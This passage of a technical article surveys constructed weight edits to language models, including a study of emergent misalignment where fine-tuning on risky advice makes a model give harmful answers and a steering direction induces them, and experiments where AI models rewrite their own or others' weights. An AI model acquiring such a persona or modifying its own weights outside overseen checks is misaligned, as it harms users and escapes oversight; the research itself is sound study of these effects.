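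Adding a constant to the score would also cut off useful reasoning, and it would encourage the model to repeat the marker after the reasoning had ended. The edit therefore has to distinguish between states. Yao collects final states from eight practice solutions to math problems and sorts them into early reasoning, the repetitive tail, and the answer. Let Δμ be the average tail state minus the average of the other two groups, and let A be the covariance of the states within the groups, with a small constant added to its diagonal. The columns of Q span the states to protect, which are the average early state, the average answer state and, where available, the average state midway through a long successful solution. The edit direction d maximizes

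(dᵀΔμ)² / (dᵀAd), subject to Qᵀd = 0

The numerator is large if the edit raises the marker's score much more in the tail than elsewhere. The denominator penalizes directions in which the states vary a lot within each group. The constraint keeps the marker's score unchanged at the protected averages, though individual states around them can still shift. The solution is

d = A⁻¹Δμ − A⁻¹Q(QᵀA⁻¹Q)⁻¹QᵀA⁻¹Δμ

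The term A⁻¹Δμ is Fisher's linear discriminant, a classical formula for separating two groups. Like C⁻¹k in ROME, it puts less weight on directions that are usually active. The rest of the formula removes whatever would affect the protected states. For example, let A = diag(1, 4, 1), Δμ = (3, 2, 1) and Q = (1, 0, 0)ᵀ. The discriminant is (3, 0.5, 1), and the constraint changes it to (0, 0.5, 1). The edit discards the first coordinate, where the groups differ most, because a protected state has a component there.

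The end marker's row w then becomes

w' = w + γ d/|d|

To set γ, Yao measures how far the marker's score lies below the leading token's at each position in the tail, and takes the third percentile of these gaps. The edit raises the marker's score in the average tail state by 1.05 times that amount. This is enough for the marker to overtake the leading token mainly where the model was already close to stopping.

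The next table shows accuracy for an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model with a limit of about 1,000 tokens. The edits come only from math solutions, so the programming column tests them on a different kind of task.

| Edit to the end marker's row | School math | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5% | 33.5% |
| Protection without Fisher's correction | 81.3% | 24.4% |
| Fisher's discriminant without protection | 88.3% | 25.6% |
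| Protected FisherGate | 85.2% | 84.2% |

The plain difference between averages, Δμ, reduced accuracy on the math problems to zero because the model repeated the end marker in every answer. Fisher's discriminant worked well on math but made 70 percent of the programs syntactically invalid, compared with 7 percent for the protected version. On held-out text, Fisher's discriminant had been slightly better than the protected version at distinguishing the repetitive tail from early reasoning, but programming performance depended on how the edit affected the states it was not meant to change.

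The edit helps mostly by saving tokens. On the full set of 1,319 school math problems, it raised accuracy from 25.7 to 87.9 percent with a limit of 1,000 tokens, but lowered it from 91.5 to 88.9 percent with a limit of 8,000. On harder competition problems with the larger limit, it raised accuracy from 60.0 to 66.2 percent. Software that ends the reasoning at a fixed point, leaving room for an answer, reached 80.2 percent on the same competition problems but used 2.6 times as many tokens.

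Yao repeated the calculation with five independent sets of eight practice solutions. In two of them, the measured gap was zero, so the formula produced no edit and the validation step rejected the result. The other three gave programming scores between 64.6 and 81.7 percent, all below the original edit's 84.2 percent. On a smaller Qwen model, an edit made in the same way raised programming accuracy from 81.7 to 87.8 percent but cut math accuracy from 24.2 to 3.1 percent and failed validation on math. In another model, the end marker consists of three ordinary tokens, so there is no single row to edit. The formula takes little computation, but someone still has to check each edit before using it.

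### The frozen-span bound

An output-layer edit can only use distinctions that the final state already contains. Yao states this limit as a theorem about any linear layer whose earlier layers stay fixed. Let each row of Φ be the layer's input features for one example, with an extra 1 at the end to allow for a bias, and let Y contain the target outputs. Whatever values an editor gives to the weights and biases, collected in a matrix Θ, the outputs are ΦΘ. Let Π be the projection onto the space spanned by the columns of Φ. Then the smallest possible total squared error is

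minimum over Θ of |ΦΘ − Y|² = |(I − Π)Y|²

To prove it, split the target into ΠY, which the columns of Φ can produce, and (I − Π)Y, which is at right angles to all of them. The error ΦΘ − Y is then the sum of two perpendicular parts, ΦΘ − ΠY and −(I − Π)Y. By Pythagoras's theorem,

|ΦΘ − Y|² = |ΦΘ − ΠY|² + |(I − Π)Y|²

ΠY lies in the column space of Φ, so some Θ gives ΦΘ = ΠY. The first term is then zero, and the second does not depend on Θ.

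Suppose two inputs have identical features but targets of 0 and 1. Any edit to the layer gives both inputs the same output c, so the squared error is c² + (1 − c)². It is smallest at c = 0.5, where it equals 0.5.

The bound is usually zero for a small sample, because a layer with thousands of input features can match the targets exactly, as it can when an edit is fitted to a few tokens of a prompt. The bound matters when an edit has to be right on many inputs.

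Yao tested the bound with images whose correct label depended on the parity of three separate patches. In a simpler version, two patches have values a and b, each 1 or −1, and the target is their product ab. A model whose features add up separate contributions from each patch can produce only weighted sums of 1, a and b. Over the four possible images, ab is uncorrelated with all three, so the best linear prediction is zero for every image. ResNet-18, an image network that pools its patches additively, stayed at about 49 percent accuracy after a constructed edit to its last layer, while full fine-tuning reached 100 percent. In a small vision transformer, attention had already combined information across patches, and the constructed edit also reached 100 percent.

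The bound applies to trained edits as well as constructed ones, so gradient descent restricted to the last layer of ResNet-18 would fail in the same way. Full fine-tuning does better here because it can change the features. A constructed edit could in principle change them too, but it would have to act on an earlier layer, where its effect on the output is no longer linear.

### Directions that are read and directions that write

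In an earlier layer, the direction on which a behavior depends may differ from the direction in which a matrix should write to change it. Suppose a matrix writes the vector (a, b) into the residual stream, and a later layer adds 3a to the second coordinate. The behavior depends only on the second coordinate, so its strength is

r = b + 3a

The model reads the direction (0, 1), but r changes fastest when the matrix writes along (3, 1). If the matrix currently writes (2, 1), then r is 7. Removing the component along the read direction leaves (2, 0), and r falls only to 6. Removing the component along (3, 1) instead leaves (−0.1, 0.3), and r falls to 0.

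Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning*, examined which directions training uses. For a matrix that computes yₜ = Waₜ at token t, the gradient of the loss is

∇L = δ₁a₁ᵀ + δ₂a₂ᵀ + …

where δₜ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the output yₜ. Each token contributes a rank-one term whose input pattern is the activation and whose output direction is δₜ. For matrices that read from the residual stream, the stream enters this formula through aₜ. For matrices that write to it, the stream enters through δₜ, which depends on everything the later layers do. Activations alone therefore reveal the directions relevant to a reading matrix, but not those relevant to a writing matrix.

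In 14 comparisons of base models with their aligned versions, Ruscio and Thompson measured how much of each weight change fell into 50 chosen directions. For the query and key matrices, which read from the stream to compute attention, the directions most active in the input held 2.08 times the share expected by chance. For the matrices that write to the stream, the directions that the output matrix amplifies most held only 1.10 times the share expected by chance. A diffuse training signal does not explain the lower figure, because in a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model, 50 of 2,048 directions held between 43 and 59 percent of the variance of the writing matrices' gradients during alignment training. These directions overlapped with the amplified ones only slightly more than chance.

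An editor can still derive an effective write direction from the output matrix when the target is a set of tokens. Ruscio and Thompson averaged the matrix's rows for tokens such as the names of capitals and chemical elements, then scaled the average to a unit vector u. They weakened u in every writing matrix by applying the projection formula for activation contrasts at half strength. This works because whatever a block adds to the residual stream also reaches the output matrix directly. The edit made the target tokens 20 to 30 times less likely on average in two base models, and 7 to 17 times less likely in six of eight aligned ones. It had almost no effect on one aligned model, for unclear reasons. On the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the edit had a large effect and random edits of the same size had almost none, but the edit also raised perplexity on unrelated text by 31 to 65 percent.

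Splitting u showed that the damage came from the part within the 50 most amplified directions. That part suppressed the tokens strongly but raised the perplexity by a factor of roughly two or more. The rest of u suppressed them by a factor of about four without measurable damage. Trained changes to the writing matrices also lie mostly outside the most amplified directions, so these directions seem to be a poor place to look for a write direction, even though they are the obvious one.

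### A persona that the model reads but an edit could not remove

The difference between reading and writing matters more for a broad behavior, which has no list of tokens to start from. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, July 2026) examines models that learn bad advice on one topic and then give harmful answers on others. All of its measurements come from Qwen2.5-14B. The model read the same response after two system prompts, one describing the writer as dangerously reckless and the other as carefully cautious. The average differences between its activations under the two prompts gave a subspace of up to four directions in each of three middle layers. Nadaf extracted this subspace before any of the fine-tuning runs that used it.

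Fine-tuning the model on risky financial advice made 27.7 percent of its answers to unrelated questions misaligned. Nadaf then repeated the training while removing the subspace from the activations at every step, but left the activations intact during the test.

| Intervention | Broadly misaligned answers | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the subspace from activations during training | 0.0% | 27.7% with ordinary training, 27.5% with a random subspace removed |
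| Remove the subspace from weight gradients during training | 26.6% | 26.7% with the same matrices trained normally |
| Add its main direction to the original model while it runs | Up to 45.4% | 0% with a random direction of the same size |

The subspace affects the behavior, since adding its main direction to a model with no fine-tuning is enough to produce misaligned answers. But preventing the writing matrices from learning to write along it changed nothing. This may be because, as in the example with r = b + 3a, a matrix that can't write along the read direction can still write along another direction that later layers convert into it.

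Nadaf also tried three weight edits without further training, and all of them failed:

- One edit removed a direction for being a misaligned assistant, after subtracting the part it shared with merely portraying villains. The edited model's tendency to favor misaligned answers fell less than its ability to portray villains.
- Another edit deleted the persona component from the trained deltas of three published misaligned models. This component was only 0.3 percent of the trained delta, and deleting it did not selectively reduce misalignment. For comparison, 12 random directions in a space of 5,120 dimensions contain about 0.2 percent of a matrix's squared size on average.
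- A third edit removed the subspace from the writing matrices of the original model in the three layers. Nadaf then added the persona direction to the activations to see whether the edited model resisted it. Misalignment reappeared at the same dose as before. When Nadaf measured the persona directions again, about 97 percent of them lay inside the subspace that the edit was supposed to have cleared.

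The three failures are not independent, because all three edits took the same basis (choice of directions) from the activations and assumed that it could be applied unchanged to the outputs of the writing matrices. Nadaf judged the edits by the probabilities the models gave to fixed pairs of answers, not by the answers the models wrote.

Another experiment suggests that a different basis might work better. Nadaf found eight directions in which the trained deltas of the three published models were concentrated. In a new fine-tuning run, these directions held 17.1 percent of the update to the writing matrices, about a hundred times the share expected for random directions. Blocking them during training lowered the misalignment measure 3.6 times as much as blocking random directions did. But the rate of misaligned answers fell only from 22.6 to 20.9 percent, and the model largely lost its preference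 for portraying bad characters convincingly when asked. Finding these directions also required models already trained to be misaligned, and nobody has yet tried removing the directions from a finished model.

The successful intervention also has a serious limitation. Removing the subspace from the activations eliminated the narrow behavior that the training was meant to teach. Reckless financial advice fell from 90.2 percent of relevant answers to zero. That advice may be part of the same persona, since it is itself reckless, or the projection might prevent the model from learning to represent a bad character at all. Nadaf did not run the test that would distinguish these explanations. Removing the subspace from an already misaligned model while it ran eliminated only 36 percent of the misalignment. The study covered only one model and one fine-tuning method, so it is unclear how widely these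 results hold.

### The gradient of the readout

Nadaf describes a further construction but did not build it. Instead of assuming that a matrix should write along the direction u that the model reads, an editor can calculate how the reading depends on the weights. For a prompt x, the reading at a given layer is

r(W) = u·h(W; x)

where h is the residual stream at that layer. The gradient of r with respect to W shows which small weight change would alter the reading fastest. It has the same form as the training gradient:

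∇r = δ₁a₁ᵀ + δ₂a₂ᵀ + …, where δₜ is now the gradient of r with respect to yₜ

Computing it takes one backward pass per prompt, in which the software works back from u through the later layers to the weights. In the two-coordinate example, δ is (3, 1). If the matrix's input at this token is a = (1, 0), the gradient is

```
δ aᵀ = [ 3   0 ]
       [ 1   0 ]
```

Subtracting 0.7 times this matrix from W changes the output from (2, 1) to (−0.1, 0.3) and lowers r from 7 to 0. This rank-one edit combines a measured input pattern with a calculated output direction, and finding them doesn't require testing candidates.

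But this calculation is also one step of training. If a developer chose r as the loss and ran gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.7, the first update would be

W' = W − 0.7∇r

which is the same matrix. A stated formula gives every entry, yet applying it is gradient descent on the weights that stops after one step. It therefore doesn't count as a constructed edit, although it differs from ordinary fine-tuning in using an internal direction as its target instead of example answers. Ordinary fine-tuning also usually relies on an optimizer that rescales each entry of the gradient, so even its first step would point in a somewhat different direction.

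At the output matrix, the same gradient can be computed without a backward pass. A token's score is w·h, so its gradient with respect to the row w is h. The difference Δμ in Yao's method is therefore the gradient of a simple objective, the end marker's average score in the repetitive tail minus its average score elsewhere. Adding Δμ to the row is one step of gradient ascent on that objective, and this edit reduced accuracy to zero. Fisher's correction and the protected states turned the harmful step into a useful edit, so a formula can add something the raw gradient lacks.

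In earlier layers, one step may not be enough even when its direction is right. The first step of fine-tuning predicted much of where Nadaf's misalignment measure would later rise, but a gradient is accurate only near the network's current weights. Suppose the later layer in the example adds 3a only when a is positive. The calculated edit still moves the output to (−0.1, 0.3), but a is now negative, so the later layer adds nothing and r is 0.3 instead of 0. The gradient with respect to the matrix's output has also changed from (3, 1) to (0, 1). A second training step would use this new gradient, but an edit calculated once from the original model could not.

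## What did the repair of a looping model show about search?

Yao, Nadaf and the other researchers discussed so far chose which formula to apply. On November 2, 2026, four researchers at MIT described an experiment in which a language model made that choice. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to make a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, better at math by changing its weights without gradients. They coined the term weight-space programming and released complete logs of the session, so other researchers could work out which parts of the edit came from a formula and which from repeated trials.

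Qwen3.5-0.8B is prone to loops in its optional reasoning mode. On MATH-500, a test of 500 competition problems, 93 percent of its answers hit the 32,768-token limit. Astra had a Python session with the weights loaded and could run the model 50 times, each time on a batch of practice problems or on texts of its choice. *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) points out that Astra's instructions mentioned looping as a possible problem, but they didn't tell it how to fix the loops. Astra changed 0.016 percent of the weights.

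| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 7.9% | 48.1% |
| GSM8K (school math) | 13.8% | 67.1% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 21.0% | 62.3% |
| MATH-500 answers that hit the token limit | 93.0% | 33.1% |

### The edit and the trials behind it

*Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* (Barry, 2026) traces the edit through the logs. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each containing a productive piece of reasoning and a looping version of it. It ran the model on all eight texts, recorded the residual stream at one layer, and subtracted the average for the productive texts from the average for the looping ones. This activation contrast, scaled to length one, is the loop direction u.

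Astra then edited the second MLP matrix in layers 15 and 19. Each column w of such a matrix is what one hidden unit writes into the residual stream, and the edit changes it to

w' = w − α(u·w)u

With α = 1, this is the projection edit used against toxicity, and the column no longer writes along u. Astra settled on α = 6, so a column that wrote a along u now writes −5a. Astra edited only the 64 columns in each layer that wrote the most along u on looping text. Each column has 1,024 entries, so the edit covers 2 × 64 × 1,024 = 131,072 weights.

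Barry's summary of the logs shows how Astra got there. The scores are for practice problems.

| Edit to layers 15 and 19 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No edit | about 9% |
| Random direction, as a control | 12.5% |
| α = 1 in all columns | 33% |
| α = 2 in all columns | 43% |
| α = 3 in all columns | 48% |
| α = 6 in only the 64 chosen columns of each layer | 55% |

The random direction had little effect, which is good evidence that u was the right kind of direction. But deleting the component along u, as the projection formula prescribes, gave only about half of the final gain. The rest came from making the edit stronger and narrower. Reversing the component may help because the other 22 layers can still write along u, and the reversed signal offsets some of what they write. Astra tested each candidate on a fresh batch of problems, so some of the smaller differences could be luck.

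### Fifteen minutes for the direction, eight hours for the rest

Astra froze the edit after about 10 hours and spent its last 17 runs of the model retesting it. Finding u had taken 15 minutes, while choosing the columns and the strength had taken about 8 hours and 28 runs.

Barry noticed that this longer part has a mathematical form that a standard solver can handle. All edited columns change by multiples of the same vector u, so each matrix gets a rank-one edit u vᵀ. At token t, it adds (v·hₜ)u to the residual stream, where hₜ is the vector of hidden-unit activations. A good v pushes looping tokens away from u and leaves productive tokens alone. The push is linear in v, so both requirements are linear inequalities:

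minimize |v₁| + |v₂| + …

subject to v·hₜ ≤ −δ for every looping token t

and |v·hₜ| ≤ ε for every productive token t

This is a linear program. Solving it determines the columns and the strength together, because minimizing a sum of absolute values tends to make most entries of v exactly zero.

Suppose there are three hidden units, with activations (4, 2, 1) on a looping token and (0, 1, 1) on a productive one, and let δ = 1 and ε = 0.1. The solution is v = (−0.25, 0, 0), which pushes the looping token by −1 and the productive token by 0. No smaller v works, because the largest activation on the looping token is 4, so a v whose entries' absolute values sum to s can push that token by at most 4s. Using the second unit alone would require v₂ = −0.5, which would also push the productive token by −0.5, five times the permitted amount.

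With real activations, no v satisfies every inequality, so Barry let the solution violate them with a penalty. He kept the eight columns per layer with the largest effect and solved the problem again for those. Each solution took about a minute on a GPU. The solver also works in repeated steps, but it uses only recorded activations and never runs the language model to score a candidate. The problem is convex, so its minimum doesn't depend on where the solver starts, and solving it is a calculation in the same sense as a least-squares fit.

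Barry tried the linear program with Astra's u and with a direction that didn't require a language model to write texts. For the second, a simple repetition detector labeled tokens in Qwen's own answers as looping or productive, and u was the difference between the averages for the two groups.

| Edit | MATH-500 | GSM8K | IFEval | Changed weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0% | 14.1% | 22.9% | 0 |
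| Astra's edit | 50.9% | 68.2% | 61.9% | 130,188 |
| Linear program, Astra's direction | 51.7% | 69.6% | 59.7% | 16,291 |
| Linear program, direction from the detector | 47.8% | 65.4% | 60.4% | 16,271 |

The linear program matched the result of eight hours of trials while changing an eighth as many weights, and most of the gain remained without Astra's texts. (Astra's edit changes slightly fewer than 131,072 weights because rounding erases some of the changes.) But Barry still took the layers from Astra, and he tuned the program's settings on 128 separate problems. The five choices that make up an edit show which parts of the search remain.

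| Choice | Astra | Barry, without Astra's texts |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Exploration of the model | Copied from Astra |
| Output direction (u) | Difference of averages | Difference of averages |
| Input pattern (v) | Projection formula, then trials of which columns to keep | Linear program |
| Strength | Trials | Linear program, with tuned settings |
| Stopping point | After about 10 hours of testing | After the second solution |

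Nobody in this comparison derived the layers from a formula. If someone had to find them again for another model, they would have to run some of the trials that were saved here.

### A push that hardly needs an input pattern

Wang and colleagues describe Astra's edit as activation steering. It pushes the activations along a fixed direction, by an amount that depends linearly on the current activations. They made the edit more effective by training the vector that sets this amount while keeping the direction fixed. They also found that Astra's short invented texts gave a substantially better direction than Qwen's real answers. Barry's results are similar, though the gap is only about four points on MATH-500.

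Barry reports that an ordinary steering vector, which pushes every token by the same amount, also stops the looping. This agrees with Fischetti's anti-loop edit, whose v was built from the steadiest hidden units. Astra's edit does vary with the input. Syed (2026) found in *A Bias in Disguise* that the 64 columns write 40 to 56 percent more along u on looping text than on finished solutions. Most of the repair apparently doesn't depend on this variation, so much of the eight-hour search went into choosing an input pattern that the edit hardly needed.

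Syed also tested a small edit found by gradient descent, a comparison the original experiment lacked. He had Qwen solve practice problems with its reasoning mode off, kept the correct solutions, and rewrote them in the format of the reasoning mode. He then trained Qwen on them, updating only the weights with the largest gradients. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, training 140 weights raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 15.4 to 39.0 percent, and training 1,398 raised it to 42.9 percent. Training 1,398 randomly chosen weights gave 16.3 percent. Each run took between two and nine minutes on one GPU, and 50 examples were enough.

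Much of this trained edit also amounted to adding a constant vector. Of the 1,398 weights, 64 percent belonged to four channels in the first three layers whose activations barely change from token to token. Qwen's linear layers have no bias terms, so changing the weights on a nearly constant channel is the easiest way to add a constant vector. Syed trained a version restricted to those four channels, worked out the vector it adds in each layer, and added the three vectors to the unedited model as it ran. On 96 problems, this scored 45.8 percent, against 42.7 percent for the trained edit and 11.5 percent for the original model, although the model closed its reasoning in fewer answers than with the trained edit.

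The trained edit and Astra's edit do different things. Under Takehi and colleagues' limit of 32,768 tokens, Astra's edit scored 52.1 percent and the trained edit of 1,398 weights scored 45.7. With 4,096 tokens, Astra's scored 6.7 percent and the trained edit 39.5. Astra's edit lets the model think for a long time, with a median of 23,000 tokens per answer, and a third of its answers still run out of tokens. The trained edit makes the model stop early and answer wrongly more often. Adding a larger trained edit, of 139,750 weights, to Astra's at half strength gave 62.2 percent. Syed chose that strength by comparing scores on the test problems, but a quarter of the strength also gave 59.8 percent, so the gain doesn't depend on that exact strength.

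### Replacing the editor with rules or chance

An editor like Astra also has to decide which kind of edit suits a problem. Yao wrote a program that chooses by fixed rules. It first looks for a matrix with abnormally large weights and clips them. If accuracy is still well below that of a reference model, it measures how far the network's internal features have shifted and how clearly good and bad examples separate. It then recalibrates the features, projects out a direction, or fits a least-squares correction, depending on those measurements and the available data. In a test of choosing and applying the right edit, the program scored 83.3 percent, compared with 33.3 percent for a language model with 27 billion parameters and the same tools. Yao limits the claim to structured problems of the kinds these tools address. The program still includes a selection step, because it keeps an edit only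 if accuracy on a validation set improves.

In the main experiments in *Self-WSP*, Qwen3.5-0.8B received a list of its own weight matrices with some statistics and proposed a change to a block of weights, which then had to pass the selection step. The best of these runs raised accuracy on GSM8K from 11.8 to 62.2 percent and on MATH-500 from 7.0 to 32.2 percent. *Self-WSP* also reports experiments that used a random sampler as the editor instead of the model.

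The proposals showed little sign of analysis. Of 11,580 proposals, 69 percent were invalid, mostly because they repeated an earlier edit or rescaled a whole matrix, which the instructions forbade. The model's written justification for one successful edit was "The cost of one chair is $11." The best single improvement raised accuracy on GSM8K to 61.0 percent. The model's stated reason for that edit was to undo an accidental multiplication by −1.9795, but the edit multiplied by about that number again instead of dividing by it.

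A random sampler with the same budget and the same rules for keeping edits scored 32.8 percent on GSM8K, about the same as the 31.9 percent from one version of the self-editing loop. On MATH-500, the self-editing model reached 17.3 percent, while the sampler found no improvement with the same budget and reached 13.6 percent with about 70 percent more attempts. That version of the loop listed the model's weight matrices in random order. When they were listed by layer instead, 62 percent of the model's valid edits went to the first layer, and the best GSM8K scores roughly doubled. All 15 of the best models from the version listed by layer changed the same few numbers, which control how quickly information about earlier tokens decays in the first layer. The list order helped the search by steering edits toward that layer, although larger practice batches probably helped too.

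Random edits give a rough idea of how hard the problem is. Of 352 single random edits, 24 improved GSM8K accuracy by more than chance variation would explain, and 78 reduced it by more than that. The best multiplied 4,096 weights by −2 and raised accuracy to 22.3 percent. This is about as good as one of Astra's simpler edits, which set 256 columns of an attention matrix to zero and scored 22.0 percent. Astra's main edit scored 66.9 percent in the same evaluation. The sampler couldn't have produced it, because it needs a direction computed from activations. The formula for u accounts for much of the gap between the best random edit and Astra's main edit.

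### Larger models editing themselves

In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave four sizes of Qwen3.5 access to their own weights. Each model could run itself 20 times and use Python with gradients blocked. The tools included a function that computes W − αuuᵀW, so the models didn't have to come up with the projection formula. In a second task, the researchers made a copy of the model, overwrote eight rows of one of its matrices with strong noise, and asked the undamaged model to repair the copy.

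| Size | Editing itself | Repairing a damaged copy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | Made no edit | Made no edit |
| 4 billion | Withdrew edits that had solved no problems in its tests | 0% before and after |
| 9 billion | Fell from 47.5% to 0% | 0% before and after |
| 27 billion | Withdrew one edit, then rose from 57.2% to 58.3% | Rose from 0% to 33.0% |

Fan and colleagues then ran eight more sessions with the largest model, in which it saw the result of one test on reserved problems before deciding whether to submit its edit. It withdrew five times. Two of the edits it submitted brought significant improvements, and the better one raised the score on 490 new problems by 6.6 points, to 63.8 percent. Every session started from the original weights, so this gain didn't build on earlier edits. The improvement again involved loops. On one problem, the original model repeated a sentence 549 times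 until it ran out of tokens, while the edited model gave an answer.

A model with 0.8 billion parameters improved itself in *Self-WSP*, while one with 9 billion reduced its own accuracy to zero in the study by Fan and colleagues. The main difference is who selected the edits. In *Self-WSP*, an outside program discarded every edit that failed on practice problems. Fan and colleagues let the models decide, and the 9-billion-parameter model submitted a bad edit after 18 tests. A reliable selection step can make up for a poor editor, at least when good edits are common enough for an unskilled editor to find one by chance.

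Hu and colleagues found that an outside editor, Astra, also gave up in six of 16 runs editing Qwen models for seven kinds of test. In those six runs, it kept the original weights because it couldn't confirm an improvement.

### What the released logs settle

Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, argued that a competent human researcher would have fixed the loops in the same way, by writing texts with and without loops, subtracting the activations, finding the weights that contribute most to the difference, and reducing them until the model improved. The logs support this description of Astra's method, which follows the steps of standard steering and direction removal. This weakens the argument that language models have a new way of understanding weights, though it doesn't make the result less useful.

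Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, objected to how Takehi and colleagues presented the result. They describe Astra as reading and writing weights "natively". In some of their experiments, Astra read printed weights without tools, but those networks had at most 172,000 weights. For Qwen, it wrote Python programs and observed the model as it ran. The repair is therefore evidence about measurement and experiment, and provides little evidence about whether Astra could diagnose a language model from its raw numbers.

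The logs also make the outcome unusually easy to check. Maier (2026) reports in *Weight-Space Programming* that an audit of all 1,125 model turns confirmed that Astra had only the permitted tools, and that an engineer at Hugging Face rebuilt the edited model from the logs. Later MATH-500 evaluations of the edit, in *Self-WSP* and by Barry and Syed, gave scores between 49.5 and 52.1 percent, slightly above the original figure.

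The logs don't show how well the method works on average. Maier notes that Takehi and colleagues ran Astra only once for each budget. With 25 model runs instead of 50, Astra reached only 14.1 percent on MATH-500, and its IFEval score was 39.9 percent, below the 49.0 percent it reached with 10 runs. Results also varied widely across the three math runs by Hu and colleagues. Claude Opus 5.5 was more consistent in Kundu's (2026) replication, *Same Fix, Different Weights*. It raised the MATH-500 score from 6.7 percent to 51.4, 55.2 and 58.1 percent with 10, 25 and 50 model runs, respectively, but Kundu also made only one attempt per budget.

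Maier also missed a comparison with simpler ways of stopping the loops, which turned out to be the most important gap. The simplest is to leave the reasoning mode off, as it is by default in Qwen. Syed measured 41.0 percent for the unedited model with reasoning off. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) cites an independent run with 44 to 52 percent, about the same as the edited model. Sampling settings also affect the score. Part of Claude's edit rescaled the model's final vector, which makes token choice more random, and that part alone raised MATH-500 to between 20.9 and 22.1 percent. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, note that the gain from Astra's edit shrinks sharply under other sampling settings. A sixfold improvement fairly describes the change in the reasoning mode under the chosen settings,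 but it is far too high as a measure of added mathematical ability.

### Why an obstacle is a favorable case

Takehi and colleagues agree that their edit lets the model finish answers it could already work out. Syed took solutions that his edited model had finished and measured how likely the original model was to end its reasoning at the same point. The probability was above one half in 94 percent of cases, but the original model rarely got to that point on its own.

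*Weight-Space Programming Changes How an LLM Uses Python for Computational Biology* (Sato, 2026) reports a similar result when Claude edited the same Qwen model to use Python better. In 64 of 600 paired comparisons, only the edited model submitted a correct value. In 36 of those 64, the original model had computed the value but hadn't submitted it properly. In 13, the edited model had corrected the calculation itself, so removing an obstacle explains much of the gain but probably not all of it.

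The same method achieved little where there was no obstacle to remove. Gemma 3 270M, a small model that rarely loops, scored 6.8 percent on MATH-500 before editing and at most 7.7 percent after Astra's edits. Claude's edit lowered the model's score by 0.8 points. The 9-billion-parameter Qwen model already solved 97.7 percent of the problems, and the best candidate that Hu and colleagues tested on it scored 97.35 percent.

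Qwen's loops also have many possible repairs, and even the same editor found quite different ones. In Hu and colleagues' most successful math run, Astra changed a single column in layer 23. It averaged the output matrix's rows for words of doubt, such as "Wait" and "Maybe", subtracted the average for words of progress, such as "Therefore" and "Next", and adjusted for the model's final rescaling. It then subtracted the resulting direction from the column, so one hidden unit now makes words of doubt less likely whenever it is active. Claude instead adjusted the output scores of "Wait" and the end-of-reasoning marker.

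| Source of the edit | What it changes | MATH-500 before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra (Takehi and colleagues) | 64 columns in each of layers 15 and 19 | 7.9% | 48.1% |
| Linear program (Barry) | 8 columns in each of the same layers | 7.0% | 51.7% |
| Astra (Hu and colleagues) | One column in layer 23 | 8.35% | 37.8% |
| Claude (Kundu) | Final rescaling and the scores of two tokens | 6.7% | 58.1% |
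| Qwen itself (*Self-WSP*) | 16 numbers that control forgetting in the first layer | 7.0% | 24.2% |
| Gradient descent (Syed) | 1,398 weights, mostly in the first three layers | 7.9% | 45.7% |

When repairs exist in so many places, a moderate number of trials is likely to find something useful. Astra's eight hours therefore reflect how it searched more than how much search the problem required.

Looping also suits a formula particularly well. Qwen produces both productive and looping text on its own, so an editor can measure the contrast directly, and a simple program can label the examples because repetition is easy to detect. The edit only has to push the model away from one state. The original weights then do the mathematics, so u and v don't have to encode how to solve a problem. But the formula supplied only the direction and a first, weaker version of the edit. Astra found the strength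 and the columns by trial, and Barry could replace those trials with a calculation only after the trials had shown which layers to edit.

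## Can constructed edits match fine-tuning on the same examples?

Takehi and colleagues didn't compare their loop repair with training on the same practice problems. In November 2026, Skianis and Likas compared constructed edits with training on the same examples. They used six tasks: finding a word's antonym, naming a country's capital, putting a verb in the past tense, translating an English word into French, doubling a number, and adding seven to a number.

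Each method got sixteen examples and had to make Qwen2.5-0.5B answer a prompt that gives a word after "Input:" and ends with "Output:". The unedited model gets at most 3 percent right, usually because it copies the input. With the sixteen examples in its prompt, it gets 89.3 percent right, so it can already do the tasks, and an edit only has to make it do them without examples in the prompt.

The table shows test accuracy in percent, averaged over up to three random choices of the sixteen examples. The rows for the four language-model editors include only completed runs.

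| Method | Antonym | Capital | Past tense | French | Double | Add seven | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt | 93.6 | 97.0 | 93.8 | 86.8 | 80.6 | 83.9 | 89.3 |
| LoRA | 90.0 | 88.0 | 93.3 | 75.2 | 99.1 | 81.7 | 87.9 |
| Trained rank-one edit | 90.7 | 87.4 | 92.5 | 73.6 | 98.8 | 86.3 | 88.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 84.2 | 87.7 | 91.4 | 82.2 | 99.5 | 80.6 | 88.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.5 | 92.4 | 90.7 | 84.2 | 96.2 | 91.0 | 90.4 |
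| GPT-6 Astra | 87.7 | 93.6 | 90.1 | 85.0 | 99.3 | 100 | 92.6 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 88.9 | 93.6 | 96.8 | 84.2 | 99.1 | 100 | 93.0 |
| Scripted gated edit | 83.9 | 90.4 | 82.3 | 37.5 | 1.4 | 0.0 | 59.2 |
| Implicit rank-one update | 11.3 | 58.8 | 8.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 12.8 |

The finished editor runs perform about as well as training. No difference between an editor and a training method remains significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The scripted edit performs far worse, and its mean of 59.2 percent overstates its performance because it weights every run equally and the script had more runs on the tasks it did well. Weighting every task equally gives about 49 percent.

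### A unit that detects the prompt format

The scripted edit copies a construction that the editors often chose. It rewrites a single unit of a gated MLP. If the unit has the rows g and r in the first two matrices and the column c in the last, it adds this to the residual stream for an input x:

silu(g·x) (r·x) c

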